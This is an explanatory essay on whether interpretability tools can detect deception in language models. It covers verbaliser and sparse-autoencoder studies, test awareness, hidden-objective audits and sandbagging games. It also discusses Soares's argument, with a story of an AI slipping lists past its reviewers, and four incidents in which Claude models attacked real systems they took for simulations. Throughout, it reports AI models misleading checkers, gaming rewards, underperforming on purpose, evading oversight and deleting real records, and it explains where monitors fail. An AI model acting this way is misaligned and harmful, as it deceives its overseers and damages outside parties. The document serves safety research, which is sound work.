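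In Mythos Preview's incident with the deleted test file, the verbaliser's explanations for about 10% of the tokens referred to how the work would be graded, including a worry about being penalised for the deletion. The model never mentioned grading in its own text, and the researchers found no active feature for it. In another task, the model used macros after being told not to, then added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. The explanations described this line as a trick to mislead an automatic checker. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about grading caused either action.

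### Checking for invented explanations

The verbaliser's explanations often contain made-up details. For example, its explanation of an activation from a poem about a rabbit included a phrase about wearing a white jacket, presented as a quotation, that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the explanations' claims about the input text and found a substantial number of false ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

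Most of the false claims were related to the text. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records might name a source that the passage didn't mention. This is probably because a related falsehood can help the reconstructor. An explanation that names the wrong Korean chronicle still conveys that the text is about Korean history. Deleting related false claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, but less than deleting true claims.

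They found that claims about general themes are generally more reliable than claims about details, and that claims recurring over several neighbouring tokens are generally more reliable than claims that appear once. These findings come from claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody can check a claim such as "the model is worried about being caught" in the same way, so there is no direct evidence that the findings hold for claims about a model's reasoning.

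The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might also add its own inferences. If an activation represents a deleted test file, for example, it could guess that the model is worried about its grade. A linear probe has much less scope for this. To check for such additions, the researchers compared the explanations with sparse-autoencoder features and found strong agreement, although features are usually less specific. They also tested whether the two models were communicating in a private code. Rewording the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

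The researchers also edited an explanation to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, had the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions into activations, and steered the model along the difference. It gave odd numbers much more often than with random steering. This is good evidence that the explanation captured something that affected the answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

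In the forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, an outside critic goes further and claims that the explanations are mostly invented and that changing the reward fixes this, but the full paper was not yet out when the post was published.

Compute also limits how widely developers can use the verbaliser, which writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads. This makes it impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens and for scanning a whole training run. Sparse autoencoders and probes need much less compute, so developers could use them to select transcripts and then examine a few closely with the verbaliser.

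### Models that notice they are being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so developers want to know when a model recognises one, even if it doesn't say so. Researchers usually can't observe what a model believes, but here they can at least compare tests with real use, where the model should seldom suspect a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the model as aware of being tested if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, gives a rate of 16% in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while programming, although the model never mentioned a test there. The rate was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

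The method flags a response if any of its 50 explanations mentions a test, so even rare mistakes can affect the results. If one explanation in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, the method would flag about 4.9% of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Transcripts from real use provide a baseline for these errors. The method flagged two of 50 real Claude Code transcripts, both of them conversations about designing tests. Taking this as the noise level, the researchers found awareness above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested.

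They also varied how test-like the situation was to check whether the awareness score changed with it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the score or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though some of the differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the score in the expected direction. The score is therefore useful for comparing one test with another, but a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model is 20% sure it is being tested.

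The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In the blackmail scenario, the explanations indicated awareness less often than the model mentioned it, and the explanations for tokens right next to such a remark didn't reflect it. The figures for Mythos Preview suggest the same weakness. Anthropic found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in its automated safety tests, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and none in the other 83%. In real Claude Code use, it found unspoken awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns. *Section 4b* divides the 7.6% as follows:

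- 6.5% of turns showed only unspoken awareness.
- 0.8% showed only spoken awareness.
- 0.3% showed both.

The model said it was being tested in about 1.1% of turns, and the verbaliser detected this suspicion in only about a quarter of those. The researchers applied the verbaliser only to the last token before each reply, so it would have missed any suspicion that formed while the model was writing. They also built a probe for test awareness, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

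Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that a scenario looked like a test. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations related to this recognition to see whether it had been making the model behave better. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cites steering a model not to think it is being tested as an example of useful work that interpretability researchers are well placed to do.

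In Mythos Preview, the researchers suppressed three directions associated with recognising a test, sensitivity to being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As a control, they steered along unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing the three directions made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more, mainly by cooperating with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even when steered, this early version of Mythos Preview misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6.

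This is mildly reassuring about Mythos Preview, because its good results don't seem to depend mainly on recognising tests. But researchers can suppress only the directions they have found. Suppression may also make the model less careful in general by making it less sensitive to monitoring, which could explain some of the extra misuse.

### Hits, silences and false alarms

In most of the Mythos Preview incidents, researchers already knew what the model had done when they looked for active features. With so many features to search, some are likely to have labels that fit the incident. The published examples are the ones where researchers found such features, and the system card doesn't report how often the same features were active in honest transcripts or inactive during misbehaviour.

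The scan of training transcripts avoids part of this problem, but its threshold still implies many false alarms. Each feature flags about 1% of transcripts like those in the reference set. If the researchers used 20 independent features, together they would flag 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of these transcripts. Because cover-ups are so rare, nearly all of the flagged transcripts would be false alarms, which Claude and the researchers would have to rule out by reading them in the later steps. Anthropic didn't report how many transcripts the scan flagged, or how many were worth reading.

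An inactive feature is even harder to interpret. In the incident with the leaked answer, no concerning feature was active when the model wrote the search that revealed it, and the researchers took this as a sign that the discovery was accidental. In the incident with the deleted test file, no feature for grading was active either, but there they concluded that the sparse autoencoder was probably too small to have learned one. Both conclusions are reasonable, because features for cheating did become active later in the first transcript, so they were evidently able to respond, and the verbaliser's output in the second was evidence that the features were missing something. Without such additional evidence, the researchers couldn't have told whether the model was innocent or the autoencoder lacked the relevant feature.

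### Blind tests where someone knew the answer

A fairer test is to give investigators a model with a secret that somebody else knows. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit the mistakes of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which claimed that reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

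Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Those three could examine both the model's internals and its training data. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal itself. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

The investigators succeeded, but this is not clear evidence that features alone can expose a hidden goal, because the successful teams could also search the training data. In a later study described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents investigated instead. They succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the invented study. The features may therefore have helped mainly by pointing the agents to incriminating documents, which developers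 looking for an unknown goal might not have.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with natural language autoencoders trained only on general data. The investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the original game. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew about the reward model's biases, not just that the model added chocolate to recipes. Anthropic reports that the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the verbaliser and no access to the training data, compared with less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the investigator asked for a recipe, saw the chocolate, and found an explanation at the start of the reply that described it as a known bias of reward models.

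Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the objective that connected them. A search for deception may run into the same problem, finding features for the topics and particular acts involved but none for the reason behind them.

The investigators failed in at least 85% of attempts, even though the choice of layer helped them. The researchers had trained the verbaliser on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model biases. Output from verbalisers trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not the reward model. Somebody auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read. When the investigator could search only the early training data, it also did well without the verbaliser, because a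 search for "reward model" found the invented study almost at once.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a game about detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. One team prepared five models, some of which performed badly on purpose in certain conditions. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models by testing their behaviour, examining their internals or training them further, but couldn't do so reliably. Some models imitated a weaker model well enough to defeat the behavioural tests. Methods that used the models' internals looked more promising but were inconclusive.

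Further training worked better for recovering the hidden abilities. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration of the task restored its full performance. Training was less effective at identifying sandbaggers, because honest models could also improve with it. That may not matter to a developer who only needs to know what a model can do, since training removes the underperformance without anyone finding the feature behind it.

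## Can a dangerous plan be assembled from harmless steps?

A search of a model's features might miss a dangerous plan, much as one missed the hidden objective in the auditing game, if each step is ordinary and only the combination is harmful. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that developers should expect such plans from a capable AI.

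He was answering researchers at large AI companies who had suggested simply training an AI not to deceive. Two problems with that were already well known. Developers who can't read the AI's thoughts can penalise only the deception they see in its output. If they penalise the thoughts that their tools detect, the AI may learn to think in ways the tools can't read. Soares describes a further problem, which would arise even in an AI that had learned to shut down its own deceptive thoughts:

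1. Whether deceiving its operators would help an AI reach its objectives is a fact about the world. Unless developers have done a remarkable job of aligning the AI, deception will often help.
2. A generally intelligent AI is good at finding and using facts that help it.
3. Training against deception teaches the AI to avoid thoughts that resemble the ones developers penalised.
4. The AI also learns general problem-solving moves, such as simplifying a problem or translating it into another form. Developers can't train these away without crippling it.
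5. As the AI becomes more capable, it combines these moves in new ways. Some combinations gain the benefits of deception without passing through any thought that it has learned to avoid.

Soares concludes that "deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts". This conclusion depends mostly on the first premise, which places the incentive to deceive outside the AI, where editing its thoughts cannot remove it. One reader compared the result to people walking around a building, who stay close to the wall because that route is shortest, without trying to outwit the architect.

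The last premise implies that early success in training against deception would prove little. An immature system may have only crude ways of arriving at deception, which training can block. As it matures, it gains more abstract ways, which are much harder to train against because they rely on general ways of thinking that the system needs.

### An AI that avoids its reviewers without thinking about them

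Soares illustrates the argument with a story about an AI helping to build a microbe with a diamond-like shell. The AI sends lists of experiments to people in a biology lab. Training has given it a mechanism that blanks out any thought resembling deception, including thoughts about how people review its work.

1. The AI checks its latest list for problems by simplifying the plan and looking for flaws, a method that has recently served it well. It notices that unusually long lists have led to disproportionately long delays.
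2. The delays occur because people read long lists before approving them, and often reject them. The AI keeps no memory of the rejected lists, so it can only extrapolate from the delays. It estimates a chance of more than 1% that this list would tie up the lab for 200 years.
3. It looks for the cause. Length matters, novelty matters, and the delays also vary with the style of the operators' questions that day. The next thoughts would concern the operators, so the mechanism blanks them out and the work stalls.
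4. The part of the AI that deals with stalled work tries another general method. It translates the problem into a graph, a network of points joined by weighted links, and searches for a route to a goal. It has solved strategy games and network-routing problems in this form.
5. Some of the points stand for operators, and some of the weights for how carefully each one checks. The search finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the list after a dozen or so much smaller requests.

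The mechanism doesn't intervene because it learned to recognise deception in ordinary descriptions, not in graphs. Extending it to graphs might make the AI worse at strategy games and routing.

The AI then translates the solution back into its original terms and finds that every step still makes sense. It already had the knowledge it needed, so it investigates why it couldn't think the problem through and discovers that its thoughts stop on certain topics. An AI could also get around the block by writing a second AI to do the job. Leaving the block out of the second AI would not itself be a deceptive act.

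No one tells a lie in this story. The AI sends genuine lists of genuine experiments, and gets them past the reviewers by choosing when to send them. That is evasion of oversight, and a perfect lie detector would have nothing to detect. (Soares warns that he hasn't checked how his use of "deception" relates to its use elsewhere.)

The story also gives interpretability researchers something to work with. The graph contains points for the operators and numbers for how carefully they check, so the AI represents the people it is evading. Anyone who could read the graph together with the plan would see the problem. The detector fails because it compares each thought with a fixed pattern. But Soares expects a real AI's thoughts to be stranger and much harder to read than the ones he invented.

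Soares calls the story unlikely and overly specific. But he argues that a capable AI must organise its thinking in some way, and that any set of tools flexible enough for hard engineering will allow combinations that nobody intended. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft, asked why the nearest way round the block would be a search through a graph instead of something more mundane. Soares thought this was a good question and left it open.

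As a more mundane example, suppose developers have trained the letting agency's model never to reason about misleading tenants. The model tracks which replies lead to viewings. Short replies, replies without attachments and summer photographs do better, so it shortens its replies, stops attaching surveys and sends pictures taken in summer. A tenant who asks about the condition of the flat now gets two sentences and some sunny pictures, and learns nothing about the damp. Each change is ordinary marketing, and the model could make them all without ever reasoning about the damp or what the tenant believes.

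This is easier to believe than the graph, but less dangerous. If the tenant asks to see the survey, the model can't work out how to respond from rules about length and photographs. To keep misleading someone who is checking, it would have to consider what she knows, which brings it back towards the thoughts its training blocked.

### Could the AI want to be honest?

The sharpest disagreement in the comments on the post concerned the third premise. One commenter pointed out that the AI in the story wants to build the microbe but merely flinches from deception. An AI that also wanted to avoid deceiving people could use all its intelligence for both goals. It would search its plans for ways they might mislead someone, much as Soares's AI searches its own for possible delays.

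The commenter gave a formula to show that two competing desires can be stable. In it, the AI tries to maximise log A + log B, where A is progress on the project and B is honesty. If the AI divides one unit of effort between them, so that A = x and B = 1 − x, the sum is largest when x is ½ and falls without limit as either A or B approaches zero. Such an agent has no reason to give up either goal. The formula proves only that such an agent is possible, and the commenter didn't claim to know how to train one.

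Another commenter doubted that training would produce it, because a concrete achievement is fairly easy to reward, while honesty rules out a vast and irregular set of behaviours. Developers would end up rewarding the project and penalising some recognisable deceptive thoughts, producing the AI in the story again. Such an AI would probably treat its flinches as obstacles when it reflected on them. The first commenter accepted that penalties were a poor plan, partly because they also punish the AI for getting caught.

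An episode from Claude Mythos Preview's training gives this reply some support. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training in February 2026 after it saw signs of cheating. Among other things, the model kept adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty, so the training had taught it to satisfy the measure of honesty. Anthropic noticed, went back to an earlier version and changed the training, so the episode doesn't show that such problems escape detection.

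Another commenter suggested that the AI's aversion to deception should cover its methods as well as its thoughts. A plan to find something that works like deception without counting as deception would then count as deceptive itself. People already apply this standard. If someone at a firm with strict rules proposed letting a search procedure choose the steps and hiring contractors to carry them out, an honest colleague would see this as a way around the rules and refuse unless the firm could check what the contractors would do. An AI could run the same check on every plan by translating it back into ordinary terms and looking at it from several angles.

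The replies questioned whether this was any easier than the original problem. A check that stayed reliable as the AI grew more capable would have to use the AI's full intelligence, and an AI that constantly used its full intelligence to stay honest would already have the goal its developers wanted to give it. A simpler restriction would limit the AI too much, because the AI learns biology through the same search that discovers deceptive strategies. An AI forbidden to consider human minds would be ignorant about people. The commenter who proposed the check was uncertain but still hoped that honesty is a simple enough goal to instil through early and careful training.

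The most useful objection for interpretability is that deception is a relation between a system and a person. An AI that plans by predicting consequences could treat a misled person as a bad consequence, like a broken machine, and avoid it by ordinary planning. Soares's second premise supports this objection, because an AI that understands the world well enough to find the weekday trick can also predict that the reviewers won't read the list. In the story, the AI even translates the trick back into ordinary terms, where it could recognise what it had done. But this only helps if the AI counts a misled reviewer as a bad outcome.

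Soares himself describes two ways to avoid this problem. Developers could make the first premise false by building an AI whose goals would not benefit from deception. Or they could ensure that the AI never combines its thoughts in ways that lead toward deceiving them. He thinks the second is possible, but only with a deep understanding of how the AI thinks. Developers would probably need to approve the subjects it may think about, and have competent people review each clever new combination that suddenly made success look more likely.

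### Cicero's sincere promises

Another discussion concerned Cicero, an AI that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. One participant had proposed that good interpretability tools would reveal any deceptiveness as it developed. Another answered that the tools would find none in Cicero, because it never lies about its intentions but betrays its allies when those intentions change. On this account, deception needs no special module or neuron, because wrongly predicting one's own future behaviour is enough. Training would even favour this error, since it makes promises more convincing.

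Suppose that on one move Cicero values keeping an alliance at 6 and attacking its ally at 4, so it plans to keep the alliance and promises the ally support. On the next move it values keeping the alliance at 5 and attacking at 7, so it attacks. Researchers who compare each message with Cicero's plan at the time will find no lie, although the ally has been misled.

The first participant replied that Cicero has to evaluate the attack to know that it is worth less, and that it would plan badly if it considered betrayal only at the moment of betraying. Someone who could read the two values, 6 and 4, would know how close the ally was to becoming a target, and would know not to trust Cicero, whether or not anything inside it counted as deception.

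The other participant agreed that Cicero considers betrayals, but thought it misled others by predicting its own behaviour too optimistically. To detect that, researchers would need a tool that could find errors in the system's model of the world and show that those errors systematically mislead others. The participant considered such a tool possible, but much harder to build than one that finds a deception neuron.

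They also disagreed about how Cicero works and didn't settle the question. The first participant doubted that its planner accounts for the effect of its messages at all. A separate language model writes them, and it is given only the current plan, not any alternatives.

If the planner weighs its options, the values it assigns to betrayal can be read. If the forecasts are wrong, people could find the pattern by comparing a log of Cicero's promises with its later moves, without looking inside the model. The first participant also expected accidental deception to become rarer as systems got better at predicting themselves. The remaining deception would then be more deliberate, and the plan for it would be easier to find.

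### When neither half of a lie looks like a lie

A lie can be impossible to detect from any one of its parts. For example, suppose a model considers the claim that a flat is dry. Let b be 1 if the model believes the claim and 0 if it believes the opposite, and let s be 1 if it asserts the claim and 0 if it denies it. Each is 1 half the time, independently of the other. The model lies whenever b and s differ, which happens half the time whatever the value of either one.

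| Belief b | Statement s | Lie? | 2s − b | Mismatch feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | −1 | 1 |

Belief alone can't detect lies, because b is 1 in half of the lies and half of the honest cases. Its AUROC is 0.5, as is that of s. A linear probe can't score both kinds of lie above both honest cases, as the earlier section on probes showed, and here its AUROC is 0.5 whatever its weights. With the score 2s − b in the table, for example, the lie that scores 2 ranks above both honest cases and the lie that scores −1 ranks below both, so the probe orders two of the four lie-honest pairs correctly.

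This holds for any choice of weights. With a weight p on b and a weight q on s, the lies score p and q, while the honest cases score 0 and p + q. Comparing p with 0 and q with p + q depends only on the sign of p, and exactly one of these comparisons is right. (If p is zero, both are ties, which count as half each.) The other two comparisons depend in the same way on the sign of q, so the total is always two out of four.

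A feature that is 1 when b and s differ detects lies with an AUROC of 1.0. The model could compute it as b + s − 2bs, which requires a multiplication that linear probes don't perform. A researcher who examined this model's features one at a time would find "believes the flat is dry" and "says the flat is dry", which are both harmless. Comparing the two would catch every lie, even if the model had no mismatch feature.

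This is an extreme case because the two kinds of lie are balanced. The letting agency's model has no reason to call a dry flat damp. If it lies only by calling damp flats dry, the last row of the table disappears, and the score s − b detects lies perfectly, with a value of 1 for the lie and 0 for both honest cases. That may be one reason why linear probes do well on some collections of lies and badly on others.

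Whether the model itself has to compute the mismatch between what it says and what it believes depends on what the lie requires. A model that tells every tenant their flat is dry doesn't need to use its belief about the flat at all. At first, it can also keep its story consistent without comparing the two. If a tenant asks whether she can put a bookcase against the bathroom wall, the model can look back over the conversation and answer as the agent of a dry flat would.

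But suppose she asks for the survey. To withhold it because it would expose the lie, the model must represent that the survey contradicts what it has said. A mismatch feature therefore seems more likely to be active when a lie is at risk of exposure than when the model first tells it, so an alarm that relied on the feature might not go off until after the lie has been told. The model might also represent only that this survey conflicts with this reply, and it could make thousands of such narrow comparisons without having a feature for lying in general.

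### Four real incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models harmed real organisations while mostly reasoning as if the targets were part of an exercise. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which a model had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet connected, and the models broke into outside systems. One published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and another deleted a real company's records.

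In August, Anthropic called one of the causes "motivated reasoning". The models may have interpreted evidence that they were on the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The September assessment calls this "biased reasoning" and defines it as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that help justify one's actions. Both documents name recklessness in pursuing the task as the other main failure.

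The models differed in what they thought they were attacking:

| Model | How its reasoning usually described the target | How often it considered otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | It clearly read new evidence as a sign of the real internet in about 1% of its actions (three cases) |
| An internal research model | Part of a sealed copy of the internet | It read 31% of the evidence as real during the stretch in which it debated the question |
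| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | It questioned ownership and permission in 1.5% of re-runs |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It raised the possibility of an unrelated third party in 1% of its reasoning passages |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the models. For example, the internal model's rate covers only the period when it was prompting itself with the question.

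Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems, so the model could recognise it but almost never did so during the task. The internal research model's figure was 66%, compared with the 31% in the table.

To trace how this developed, the researchers paused Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it said they might about 88% of the time. Roughly 200 actions later the rate was about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the software.

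They also changed the evidence and let the model continue. When they added clearer signs of a real system just before the model committed to the plan, the share of responses in which it considered that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took the harmful step stayed at about 45%. The model stopped using its original route only when told explicitly that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative 22% of the time. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of attempts when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

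Beliefs mattered to the other models. The internal research model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. In re-runs from that point, it stopped only 5.5% of the time, but it stopped every time when the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, and a lack of permission held it back. A notice that outsiders had no access cut its actions against the company from about 69% of re-runs to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition cut them to zero.

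### How far the incidents bear out the argument

The incidents support Soares's claim that danger can depend on a fact about the world. The models had been asked to attack a practice target, and the same actions were harmful against a real company. A feature for breaking into computers would presumably have been active in both cases, so it could not have shown when the exercise became a real attack.

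They also fit his claim about general problem-solving. Anthropic notes that such tests favour persistence and creativity in working round obstacles, and that agents often look for other routes when they can't complete a task. Two of the models searched more widely after their practice target became unreachable. These habits are useful when a model is fixing a bug, so developers wouldn't want to train them away.

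But the incidents differ from the story, because the models didn't slip past a mechanism that was blocking their deceptive thoughts. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the evidence, no goals beyond the task and no coordination with other models, and the models' aggressive actions were plain in the transcripts. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. Anthropic also blames the set-up, because the models were told they had no internet access and, in one case, the fictional target shared a name with a real company.

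A single disposition may explain some dangerous behaviour better than a new combination of harmless steps does. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks where it could cheat, and the model became strongly motivated to score well. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. It hadn't done this to the same degree before that training. If a general drive to succeed by any means causes such behaviour, researchers might be able to find a feature for it, much as they found emotion vectors that affected cheating and blackmail.

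Motivated reasoning is hard to catch with detectors that look for a mismatch between what a model believes and what it says. In the toy case, suppose the model persuades itself that the damp flat is dry before it replies. Its belief b and statement s are then both 1, so even a perfect mismatch feature is inactive, and the tenant is no better off than if the model had lied. To detect this, researchers would need to compare b with a third quantity, e, for what the survey supports.

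Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos 5 hadn't fully persuaded itself that its environment was simulated. In 44 of the 234 actions where its reasoning called the environment simulated, the natural language autoencoder's explanations contained a signal that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text questioned the simulation. Anthropic also used a method that measures how strongly an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. It found traces of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

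Mythos 5's answers to direct questions were also suggestive. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told its answer was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Anthropic treats the readings of the activations as weak evidence. In 4% of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions, the explanations of its activations repeatedly described the model as rationalising, using phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing out an argument for the simulation, so the phrase may only describe the text. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, but doubts that its stated confidence was entirely genuine. The model's beliefs were so unstable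 that there may be no fact about whether b was 0 or 1.

### Reading relations instead of parts

If Soares is right, inspecting thoughts or features one at a time cannot prove that a plan is safe. The toy case shows the same for lying, without any assumptions about advanced AI. It might still work to read several things together, such as a belief and a statement, a plan and its predicted effects, or the whole of a long transcript. It is also possible that a recognisable feature will usually be active anyway, as features for concealment were during some of Mythos Preview's cover-ups.

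One commenter on *Deep Deceptiveness* suggested feeding an AI's finished plan back into the AI and reading whether it recognised the plan as deceptive. This check wouldn't depend on which thoughts had produced the plan, so the graph in the story wouldn't hide the deception. However, the AI might have learned to write plans that it would later misread.

Anthropic tested a monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. It would have caught the other incidents. Newer monitors, which step in when a model tries to break out of its test environment, catch the behaviour reliably.

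Reading the whole transcript is therefore not always better than reading part of it. The copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence alone did far better than the model that had seen everything, because they hadn't read its reasons for dismissing the evidence. A useful monitor might have one reader judge the evidence without the model's commentary, then compare that judgement with what the model said. The reader would also have to recognise simulations, or it would stop legitimate exercises.

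The roughly 12 million active features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest autoencoder form about 72 trillion possible pairs, and even 300 features on a single token form nearly 45,000, so researchers have to decide in advance which relations to check. For lying, an obvious choice is the relation between belief and statement, and for motivated reasoning it is the one between evidence and belief. But in Soares's story, the telling relation was between the day of the week and how carefully one person reads.

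## Can deceptive intent be spread out or dormant, so that no feature shows it?

The AI in Soares's story gets past its reviewers without ever intending to deceive them. A model could also have that intention without any feature showing it. The intention might be spread through the activations in a form that a list of features doesn't capture. Or it might be dormant, a tendency stored in the model that doesn't affect its activations until a particular context triggers it.

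### A faint signal in many features

A concept spread over several neurons may still be easy to find. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, neurons 1 and 3 chair, and neurons 2 and 3 bread. No single neuron stands for cats, but a probe that adds the activations of neurons 1 and 2 and subtracts that of neuron 3 gives 2 for a cat and 0 for a chair or bread.

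The problem is worse if each feature is only weakly related to the concept. Suppose 100 features of the letting agency's model vary randomly from reply to reply, with a standard deviation of 1, and each is 0.2 higher on average when the model is misleading a tenant. Each has an AUROC of about 0.56, so a researcher checking them one by one would reasonably discard them all. But their sum is 20 higher on average for misleading replies, and if the features vary independently, its standard deviation is only 10, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, the sum catches about 37% of the misleading ones.

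If deceptive intent is spread thinly across many features, a search for a deception feature can miss it even though a probe can still detect it. But the probe needs labelled examples of deception to learn its 100 weights, and researchers had hoped feature lists would let them do without such examples.

Something similar happens with a related concept, harmful intent in users' requests, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect in 2025. A probe on the whole activation was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder did much worse. A combination of about 20 features fit the training examples but did worse than the probe on new kinds of request. More generally, Astral Codex Ten reports that attempts to use feature lists for work such as lie detection mostly failed to beat simpler methods, and that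 different teams mapping the same model got different results.

### Rings and stranger codes

Some concepts take up more than one dimension. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models such as GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow in equal steps of about 51 degrees, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), so you need the second number to tell them apart.

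A probe for deception could fail if different kinds of deception lay around a ring like this one, with honest replies at its centre. A probe trained on the kind at Tuesday's position would give that kind a score of 1 and honest replies a score of 0. The kind at Friday's position, nearly opposite, would score −0.90, so the probe would rank those lies below honest replies. Measuring the squared distance from the centre instead would give 1 for every kind of deception and 0 for honest replies.

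No one has shown that deception is spread out in this way. The standard probe ranked false denials of knowledge below honest replies, but the wording of the denials is a simpler explanation. The idea still isn't far-fetched, since Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal.

A model might also store a concept without using a direction. In the discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith points out that everything in a network could correspond to an interpretable feature even if the format was "more complicated than linear". Róbert Csordás and colleagues found an example in 2024 when they trained small recurrent networks, an older type of model that reads a sequence one step at a time, to repeat sequences. The networks distinguished positions in the sequence by the size of the numbers they stored rather than by direction.

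Suppose, for example, that the letting agency's model numbers the topics tenants ask about from 1 to 5, stores the number, and adds 0.1 whenever its answer is misleading. A value of 3.1 then means a misleading answer on topic 3. The digit after the decimal point identifies every misleading answer, but a linear probe that reads this value mostly picks up the topic. The misleading answer has the higher value in only 15 of the 25 ways to pair a misleading answer with an honest one, which gives an AUROC of 0.6.

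Such codes may well be rare for anything a language model uses often. Each layer of a transformer begins by taking weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream, so information stored along a direction is the easiest for later layers to use. Linear storage is therefore likely, but exceptions are possible. A more flexible probe could read some of these exceptions, but it might compute the answer itself from information that the model never combines.

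### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder describes each activation as a sum of features plus an error, the part the features can't reproduce. Suppose the letting agency's model has the activation (6, 3, 1) while it denies the damp, and the autoencoder describes this as a feature for property adverts, (6, 0, 0), plus a feature for polite replies, (0, 3, 0). The features sum to (6, 3, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0, 1). They account for 45/46, or about 98%, of the activation's squared length. But if only the third number differs between lies and honest replies, the signal is entirely in the error.

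Autoencoders tend to leave out rare features because training reduces their average error over a huge amount of text. Learning a feature of size 1 that is present on one token in ten reduces the average squared error by 0.1, while learning a feature of the same size that is present on one token in a million reduces it by only 0.000001. Features that represent a model lying to its own users may well be among the rare ones.

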